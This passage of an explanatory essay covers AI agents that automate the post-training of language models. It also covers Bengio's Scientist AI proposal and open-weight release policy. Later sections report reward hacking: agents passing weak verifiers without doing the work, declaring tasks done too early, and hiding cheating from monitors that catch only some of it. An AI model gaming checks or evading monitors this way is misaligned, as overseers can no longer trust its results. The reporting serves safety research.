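Lim and colleagues then gave Opus 4.6 three substitutes for experience: a journal of its experiments, a library of advice from open-source training software, and a second agent that diagnosed problems with each version of the model being trained. They chose Opus 4.6 because several newer Claude models gave less consistent results or trained on test questions. Opus 4.6 had to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base for three of the tests, with three runs of each.

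On its own, Opus 4.6 closed 48.6% of the gap to Alibaba's tuned version. With all three aids it closed 75.1%, and its HumanEval score rose from 32.0% to 62.8%. Without the diagnosing agent, the figure fell to 56.8%. So a good deal of practical experience can be written down, at least in a form an agent can use.

However, the aids didn't teach the agent when to give up on an approach. It followed all 22 of the diagnosing agent's suggestions about details and none of the 21 about changing strategy. On HumanEval, the agent noted in its journal that SFT had stopped helping, but it never ran the RL script it wrote.

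In another experiment, a person told the agent to switch strategy partway through a run. The agent then scored up to 17.4 points higher than when it continued from the same point on its own. It could evidently carry out the other strategy once someone chose it. An experienced person could supply what was missing with a single instruction, but a newcomer might not know when to give it or what it should be.

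### Systems that search more widely

One remedy is to make the search for a good strategy part of the software. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TREX*, released in April, divided the work between two agents. The Researcher reads papers, plans experiments and studies the results, while the Executor writes and runs the code. Each experiment can branch into further experiments, and TREX decides which branch to extend by calculating

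$$\mathrm{UCT}(v)=\frac{Q_v}{N_v}+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{P(v)}}{N_v}}$$

$Q_v$ is the total reward on branch $v$, $N_v$ is the number of times the system has visited it, and $N_{P(v)}$ is the number of visits to the experiment it branched from. The first term favors branches that have done well, the second favors branches that the system has hardly tried, and the constant $c$ sets the balance between them.

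If $c$ is 0.5 and the parent experiment has 10 visits, a branch with 7 visits and an average reward of 0.6 scores about 0.89. A branch with 2 visits and an average reward of 0.5 scores about 1.04, so TREX tries this less-explored branch next, despite its lower average. This scoring forces some of the changes of direction that agents rarely make by themselves.

TREX improved Qwen3-1.7B on all ten tasks it was tested on, which included law, finance and chemistry. On a molecule-design test, the model's score rose from 0.182 to 0.681, slightly above that of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. Specialists had gained 0.189 and 0.139 on the same test by fine-tuning two Llama models. In finance, TREX gained 0.205, about as much as specialists had gained by applying a three-stage pipeline to a much larger Qwen model. The starting models differed, so these are not direct comparisons between agents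 and people. TREX also reports the best of up to 20 rounds for each task, which probably inflates its results a little.

The results depended on the model that planned the experiments. With Gemini 3 Pro as the Researcher, 38 of 200 attempted changes brought an improvement, compared with 17 for Qwen3-Next-80B, whose weights are public. The Qwen version still improved the score on every task, although it relied on Anthropic's closed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the code.

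*TrainExplorer* (2026), from Alibaba and several Chinese research institutions, followed in November. It gives its agents a library of more than 300 papers on training, which a planning agent uses to list possible strategies, including RL. Other agents then change one component of the training at a time and compare the result with the previous version. If an agent added new data and changed the learning rate at the same time, it couldn't tell which change had helped.

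The table lists PostTrainBench scores collected in *TrainExplorer*, with the best score from March for comparison. The later scores come from a slightly revised version of the benchmark, but the scores of two agents in both lists changed by only about 1 point or less.

| Model acting as the agent | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | TrainExplorer | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 36.2% |
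| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 32.9% |
| Kimi K3 | Claude Code | 32.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Code | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 27.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | Claude Code | 23.2% |

On all seven tests, GPT-5.6 Sol and TrainExplorer both beat the untrained models given examples, so better formatting can no longer explain the best results. Both still trail the developers' versions on every test except function calls, and the gap is widest in creative writing.

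GLM-5.2 scored 7.3 points higher with TrainExplorer than in Claude Code. TrainExplorer changed its training objective or data source between 37.5% of consecutive training runs, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. In a trial on one base model, the full system scored 37.8%, compared with 32.5% without the planning stage and 34.2% without the rule of changing one component at a time. A supervisor might teach a new researcher to plan and to change one component at a time, and TrainExplorer builds both habits into software that others could copy. A group using it with GLM-5.2 also wouldn't have to rely on a leading company's closed model.

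### Teaching models to train models

Another approach is to train the agent itself to do this work better. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) turned published research into 281 practice tasks and recorded frontier models working on them. They discarded sessions that involved cheating, brought no improvement, or showed bad habits, such as trying one recipe after another without looking at what the model got wrong. They then fine-tuned two Qwen models on the remaining 324 sessions.

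The larger one, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, rose from 13.1% to 30.0% on PostTrainBench. GPT-5.5 scored 27.8%, GLM-5.2 29.5% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 36.4% under the same conditions. The researchers used a weaker GPU than the official one and downloaded useful datasets in advance, so these scores are not strictly comparable with those in the table above.

Gao and colleagues released their code and data, so other groups can start with a fairly small model that already has some skill at training. The result also fits the borrowed-model view unusually well, because even the practical experience came from recordings of stronger models. *RSI-Prime* (2026) refines the method by labelling individual decisions in such recordings, so the student imitates only the good ones.

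These projects teach by imitation. In *ai-trains-ai trainer agent (LoRA adapter, step 34)*, the developer Danau5tin instead used RL to train an agent that writes RL training jobs. For each task, the agent produces an environment, a scoring rule, a dataset and a settings file. The system then uses these to train a Qwen model of 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters with GRPO, and tests the model on questions hidden from the agent. The agent's reward depends mainly on how well the small model does and how much it has improved.

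After about 1,750 such jobs across the project, the results were promising but uncertain. On a kind of task left out of training, the average reward rose from 0.399 to 0.545 by step 34, then slipped to 0.49 by step 54. Each average comes from only 10 attempts. Some of what the agent learned was very simple, such as choosing the larger of the two Qwen models, which rose from 42% to 95% of jobs.

Companies are also packaging some of this expertise for ordinary coding agents. Nvidia's *How to Run an Autoresearch Workflow with RL Agent Skills* describes using these agents to set up, launch and monitor RL experiments. Nous Research, a developer of open models, gives its Hermes agent built-in commands for starting, checking and stopping RL runs. These tools mostly help with setup and operation, which agents already do fairly well.

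### Cheap practice and expensive runs

At the scale of PostTrainBench, training one model with Opus 4.6 cost around $50, which someone who has never trained a model could afford. The agent cost $600 to $750 for all 28 runs, and each run needed up to about $30 of GPU time. The best score on the benchmark rose from 23.2% to 39.0% between March and November.

Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page describes the overall score as a measure of broad competence in post-training. The agent does need that competence, but it trains each model for a single test. None of these experiments shows that an agent can turn a base model into a good general assistant. Training a broadly capable agent would be harder still, because it also requires good environments and the software to run them. The closest task to this in *TREX* involved using tools over several steps, and the best score rose only from 58.2% to 65.2%.

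Trial and error also becomes much more expensive with larger models. TREX's experiments were small enough to allow many failed attempts, but twenty runs like Tmax's main one would cost $60,000 to $120,000 in GPU time. A specialist who could rule out most of those runs in advance would save a small group most of that money. An agent could do the same if it learned how, but a benchmark with a single GPU and a 10-hour limit gives little evidence of whether it can.

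## What the spread means for limiting agentic AI

Some AI safety researchers think the greatest danger comes from agents, because a system that pursues goals may pursue ones its developers didn't intend. They propose building powerful AI that doesn't act on its own. The spread of agent training is a problem for that plan, because restraint by the leading developers achieves less if others can build agents anyway.

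### Scientist AI

The best-known proposal comes from Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer who founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that both usual training methods can give a model unwanted goals. A model that imitates people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. A model trained by RL may learn that staying in operation and gaining resources help with almost any task, or it may tamper with its reward.

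They propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts instead of acting. One part generates theories to explain data, and another uses them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. Scientists could use the system for research. It could also serve as a guardrail for an agent by estimating how likely the agent's next action is to cause harm and blocking it if the risk is too high. In LawZero's overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system). They plan to increase intelligence and limit the other two.

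In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, gave the idea a mathematical form. Their predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and training must never reward a prediction for what happens after people see it. This excludes the way outsiders now train terminal agents, where the reward depends on what the agent has done to the computer. The main result is a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

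$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor})\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}$$

All possible predictors can be sorted into groups by how far they are from the training target. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. If no group has more than one dangerous predictor in a million, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times more common, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most 0.1%. Rewarding outcomes could make the multiplier much larger, because training could then favor some predictors for their effects on the world.

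The proof establishes the inequality under stated assumptions. Bengio and Richardson's team argue that both quantities are small but have not measured them in a real system. They also set requirements for preparing the data but do not give a finished method. Their guarantee covers only harm from goals hidden in the predictor, not harm from people who misuse the predictor or from agents built on top of it.

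### The objection from diffusion

The objection to relying on restraint has three premises:

1. Capable models exist that are not agents, or are only weak ones.
2. The know-how to train such models into agents is public.
3. Some developers will use it.

If all three are true, restraint by the leading developers is not enough to prevent dangerous agents.

Bengio accepts much of this. The 2025 paper warns that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent without further training, by asking it how to achieve a goal, carrying out its advice and reporting the results back to it. It concludes that global coordination is the only solution to this kind of competition.

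It is hard to dispute that some developers will use the know-how, because many already do. Bengio and Cohen's team list profit, military rivalry and a wish to see AI replace humanity as motives for building powerful agents. In the comments on *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, a reader posting as Linch wrote that an army whose AI only advises soldiers where to aim would be at a disadvantage against one whose AI fires the weapon. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, expected many people to ask a Scientist AI how to build superintelligence without asking whether it was safe. He expected others to then rush to build it before the reckless ones did.

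*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a developer who gives up agents may fall behind in science too. Experiments are often the best way to find out what causes what, and a system that can't run them has to rely on other people's data. A commenter replied that such a system could still learn a lot about causes from human writing. The post also points out that an honest answer to a question like how to cure cancer might include a plan for building an agent.

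Bengio's answer to the competitive problem is a safer agent. In an April 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, Bengio described using the predictor to estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then choosing actions based on those estimates. Developers might accept such an agent if it performed as well as the ones they have. But the July paper leaves the safety of agents for later work, and money is a serious obstacle. LawZero had raised about $35 million by then, while training a model as large as the leading ones would cost billions.

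### Whether open recipes produce broad agents

The premise about public know-how is the weakest of the three. The objection to limiting agentic AI holds only if public recipes produce agents capable of many kinds of work, because an agent that can only repair one kind of software bug is no reason to give up on restraint.

Some evidence suggests that they do. Tmax's training on terminal tasks also improved its model's results in mathematics and in unfamiliar harnesses. Yao and colleagues tested this more directly. They sorted their terminal tasks into eight fields and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 800 tasks from only two of them, debugging and systems. The table shows the share of held-out tasks that the model solved.

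| Field | After SFT | After RL on two fields |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging (trained) | 43.5% | 52.2% |
| Systems (trained) | 26.2% | 46.4% |
| Building software | 34.4% | 45.9% |
| Data | 29.2% | 47.7% |
| Graphs | 28.1% | 53.1% |
| Numerical work | 45.5% | 57.6% |
| Security | 21.9% | 46.9% |
| Text | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| All | 32.3% | 49.2% |

The model improved by 11 to 25 points in the six fields it was not trained on during RL. Training on all eight fields raised the overall score only a little further, to 53.9%. The test had roughly 300 tasks, so the score for any one field is uncertain, but improvement in all six is unlikely to be luck.

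However, one program generated all the tasks, and they all took place in a terminal. Results on less similar work are worse. RL left DeepSWE weaker on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Gnani's model weaker at making two tool calls at once. So a public recipe can produce an agent useful for many terminal tasks, but no outside project has used one to produce an agent as capable and broad as the leading products.

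The recipe that Ivison and colleagues published added almost nothing to a stronger starting model, Qwen3.6-27B, on Terminal-Bench 2.1, probably because Alibaba had already trained it on similar work. Anyone who wants a capable agent can download a model like this, or a much stronger one such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and connect it to a harness. The public recipe hardly matters for the strongest open models, because their developers have already done the agent training. The objection still holds in a revised form, that the threat to restraint comes mainly from a few companies' decisions to release weights and much less from the many people who can run GRPO.

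The public know-how would matter more for a strong model with no agent training. The nearest example is DeepSeek-V3-Base, which RL alone turned into R1-Zero. The big gains there were in mathematics, but they suggest that a public recipe adds most to a model that has a great deal of knowledge and little practice at using it. A Scientist AI would fit that description. If its developer released the weights, a well-equipped group could probably train it into an agent, and the public know-how would then threaten the plan.

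Few groups could do this at full scale. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise. But one group would be enough, because it could publish the modified weights for others to download.

### What restraint could still achieve

Restraint by the leading developers could still delay the most capable agents. The best open-weight models are about three months behind the best public closed ones, so the delay would be short if the leaders stopped and everyone else continued at the same speed. But the trailing companies would probably slow down without new products or outputs from the leaders to learn from. The length of the delay therefore depends on how much of their progress comes from learning from the leaders, which nobody outside the trailing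 companies has been able to measure.

Governments could limit computing power instead of ideas. Bengio and Cohen's team expect the danger from agents to grow with the computing power behind them, since complex plans require more of it. A limit somewhere between Tmax's roughly 3,000 GPU-hours and R1's 147,000 would exempt most academic work but still cover large RL runs. It would not cover a small run on a powerful downloaded model, because most of the computing went into that model before its release.

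Limits on releasing weights would deal with that gap, but they have to come before the release, because developers can delay a release but can't reverse it. Tse and colleagues, from the Chinese safety organization Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI), therefore recommend judging a model by what a well-resourced group could train it to do, not just by how it behaves on release. They also want developers to repeat safety tests after any major change in post-training methods, tool use or agent abilities. This makes their framework more relevant to training recipes than a policy covering only the finished model.

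They recommend releasing risky models in stages, and give GLM-5.3 as an example. Selected security partners tested it first, then other users got access through Z.AI's servers, and finally Z.AI published the weights. Staging gives the developer time to find problems before it publishes the weights and loses control of the model.

The framework leaves out loss of control because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. The diffusion objection offers an argument, though not yet evidence, that it might, since each additional group that trains agents could be careless. Z.AI has a commercial interest in the answer because it publishes the weights of its own models.

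In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) accept that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk, according to Tse and colleagues. Bengio, Clare and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. They describe safeguards that survive further training as a promising idea that has so far been hard to make robust.

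Filtering dangerous material out of a model's original training data seems to last longer, because later training can't easily add the missing knowledge. It is less suited to agents, which can look up that knowledge with their tools. It also doesn't stop anyone from using the reinforcement-learning recipe to train a model to pursue goals.

Withdrawing the methods is no longer realistic, because anyone can copy the papers and the software. A developer that wants to slow the spread can only keep its next method private. Controls would be more effective on the know-how and resources that are still scarce, namely large-scale computing, good training environments and the weights of the strongest models. Bengio wants countries to go further and agree to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits, and not use it to dominate others.

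### Whether safety practice travels with the recipe

The spread of agent training is less worrying if people who copy the recipe also copy the precautions, but the early record is poor. DeepSeek's final training stage for R1 was partly meant to make harmful answers less likely. The replications of 2025 concentrated on reasoning, and none rebuilt the full pipeline. This was sensible for research on mathematics, but it left the best-known public versions of the recipe without a safety stage.

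Starting from a model that already refuses harmful requests doesn't fully solve this. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safety training. A group that trains a downloaded model to use a terminal therefore has to repeat the safety tests, even if it doesn't intend to change how the model responds to dangerous requests. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight AI, warns that capable open models are spreading rapidly while safety standards remain uneven across the industry.

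Training with weak verifiers can teach an agent to fake its solutions. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) measured how common such verifiers are in five public collections of terminal tasks. They told agents to look for ways to pass the checks without doing the work, and ran more than 40,000 attempts on 1,860 tasks. After a second round of attempts and some manual checking, they confirmed that 331 of the tasks, or 18%, were exploitable.

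In each collection, between 13% and 24% of the tasks were exploitable, including 14 of the 89 expert-written tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Most of the 331 exploitable tasks came from SETA, a collection that Ivison and colleagues also used for training. Their model still improved on Terminal-Bench after training on SETA, so a collection can be useful even if some of its verifiers are weak.

These figures show how often an agent can cheat when told to, not how often it would cheat without being told. Models also differed in how they responded to the instruction. In the second round, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task properly in 42% of attempts, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4 and 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

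The 18% is much lower than the share of faulty tasks in either audit of Tmax's data, but those audits covered different tasks and counted faults that a language model noticed by reading. *Terminal Wrench* counts only weaknesses that an agent exploited, so its evidence is firmer, but it will have missed some weaknesses.

In an early experiment by Yao and colleagues, an agent learned to declare itself finished too early because the reward was badly designed. The experiment used TermiGen, an open set of environments. Half of the reward depended on the share of tests passed, and the agent earned the other half only by passing them all. Passing eight tests out of ten therefore earned 0.4 out of 1, which made it worthwhile to finish part of a task and stop. The reward rose during training while scores on outside benchmarks fell.

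When they repeated the run from a model with broader SFT, the benchmark scores improved instead. They attribute this to the model having the skills to do the work, so that it relies less on shortcuts. If so, the risk is greatest for groups with weak starting models and narrow data, which tend to have the least money and experience.

### What open environments let researchers study

Bercovich and colleagues could find these weaknesses only because the tasks were public. Outsiders can't run the same test on the leading developers' private environments, so they can't tell whether those are better. The developers have more money for checking, but their vendors also struggle with quality.

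*Terminal Wrench* also includes 3,632 records of agents cheating and 2,352 of agents solving tasks honestly, which other researchers can use to test monitors. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how suspicious each record was. The table shows how many cheats it caught at the threshold where it wrongly flagged 5% of the honest attempts.

| What the monitor could read | Cheating attempts caught |
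|---|---|
| Everything the agent wrote and did | 82% |
| The same, with mentions of cheating rewritten | 62% |
| Only the agent's actions and their results | 44% |

The 82% is probably too high, because the agents' reasoning in those records often mentions the instruction to cheat. An agent that had learned to cheat in training would have no such instruction to mention. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 attempts are cheats and the monitor can read only the actions. It would catch 44 of the cheats and wrongly flag 45 of the 900 honest attempts, so about half of its warnings would be false alarms. A developer who relied on it to clean up training data would discard honest attempts and keep more than half of the cheats.

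Other researchers soon used the dataset. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) used it two months later to study less expensive monitors. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses it to study ways to remove bad habits that a model picks up during RL. One set of its experiments used a model with 135 million parameters in six small environments where a monitor can detect only some cheating. Penalizing the detected cheating did not eliminate the rest. A developer who punishes only visible cheating could therefore end up with a model whose remaining cheating is harder to see. A university group can afford to study this problem with a model this small and a public RL method.

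Outside researchers have also built better tests. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds known weaknesses to the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, so that a program can detect with certainty when an agent has exploited one. Researchers can then check, for example, whether asking an agent not to cheat makes any difference. The method detects only cheating that uses the added weaknesses, so an agent that passes could still be cheating in another way.

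On present evidence, the safety arguments for publishing environments and training code are stronger than those against. The open agents are far weaker than the best closed ones, so publishing their recipes adds little to the danger from the most capable agents, and academics have used the releases to find and repair faults. The case for releasing the weights of the strongest models is less clear, because doing so gives others a capable agent straight away and no one can take the weights back.

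Even for environments, the benefit depends on people using the repaired versions. Anyone who downloaded Tmax's tasks before the repairs can keep using the originals.
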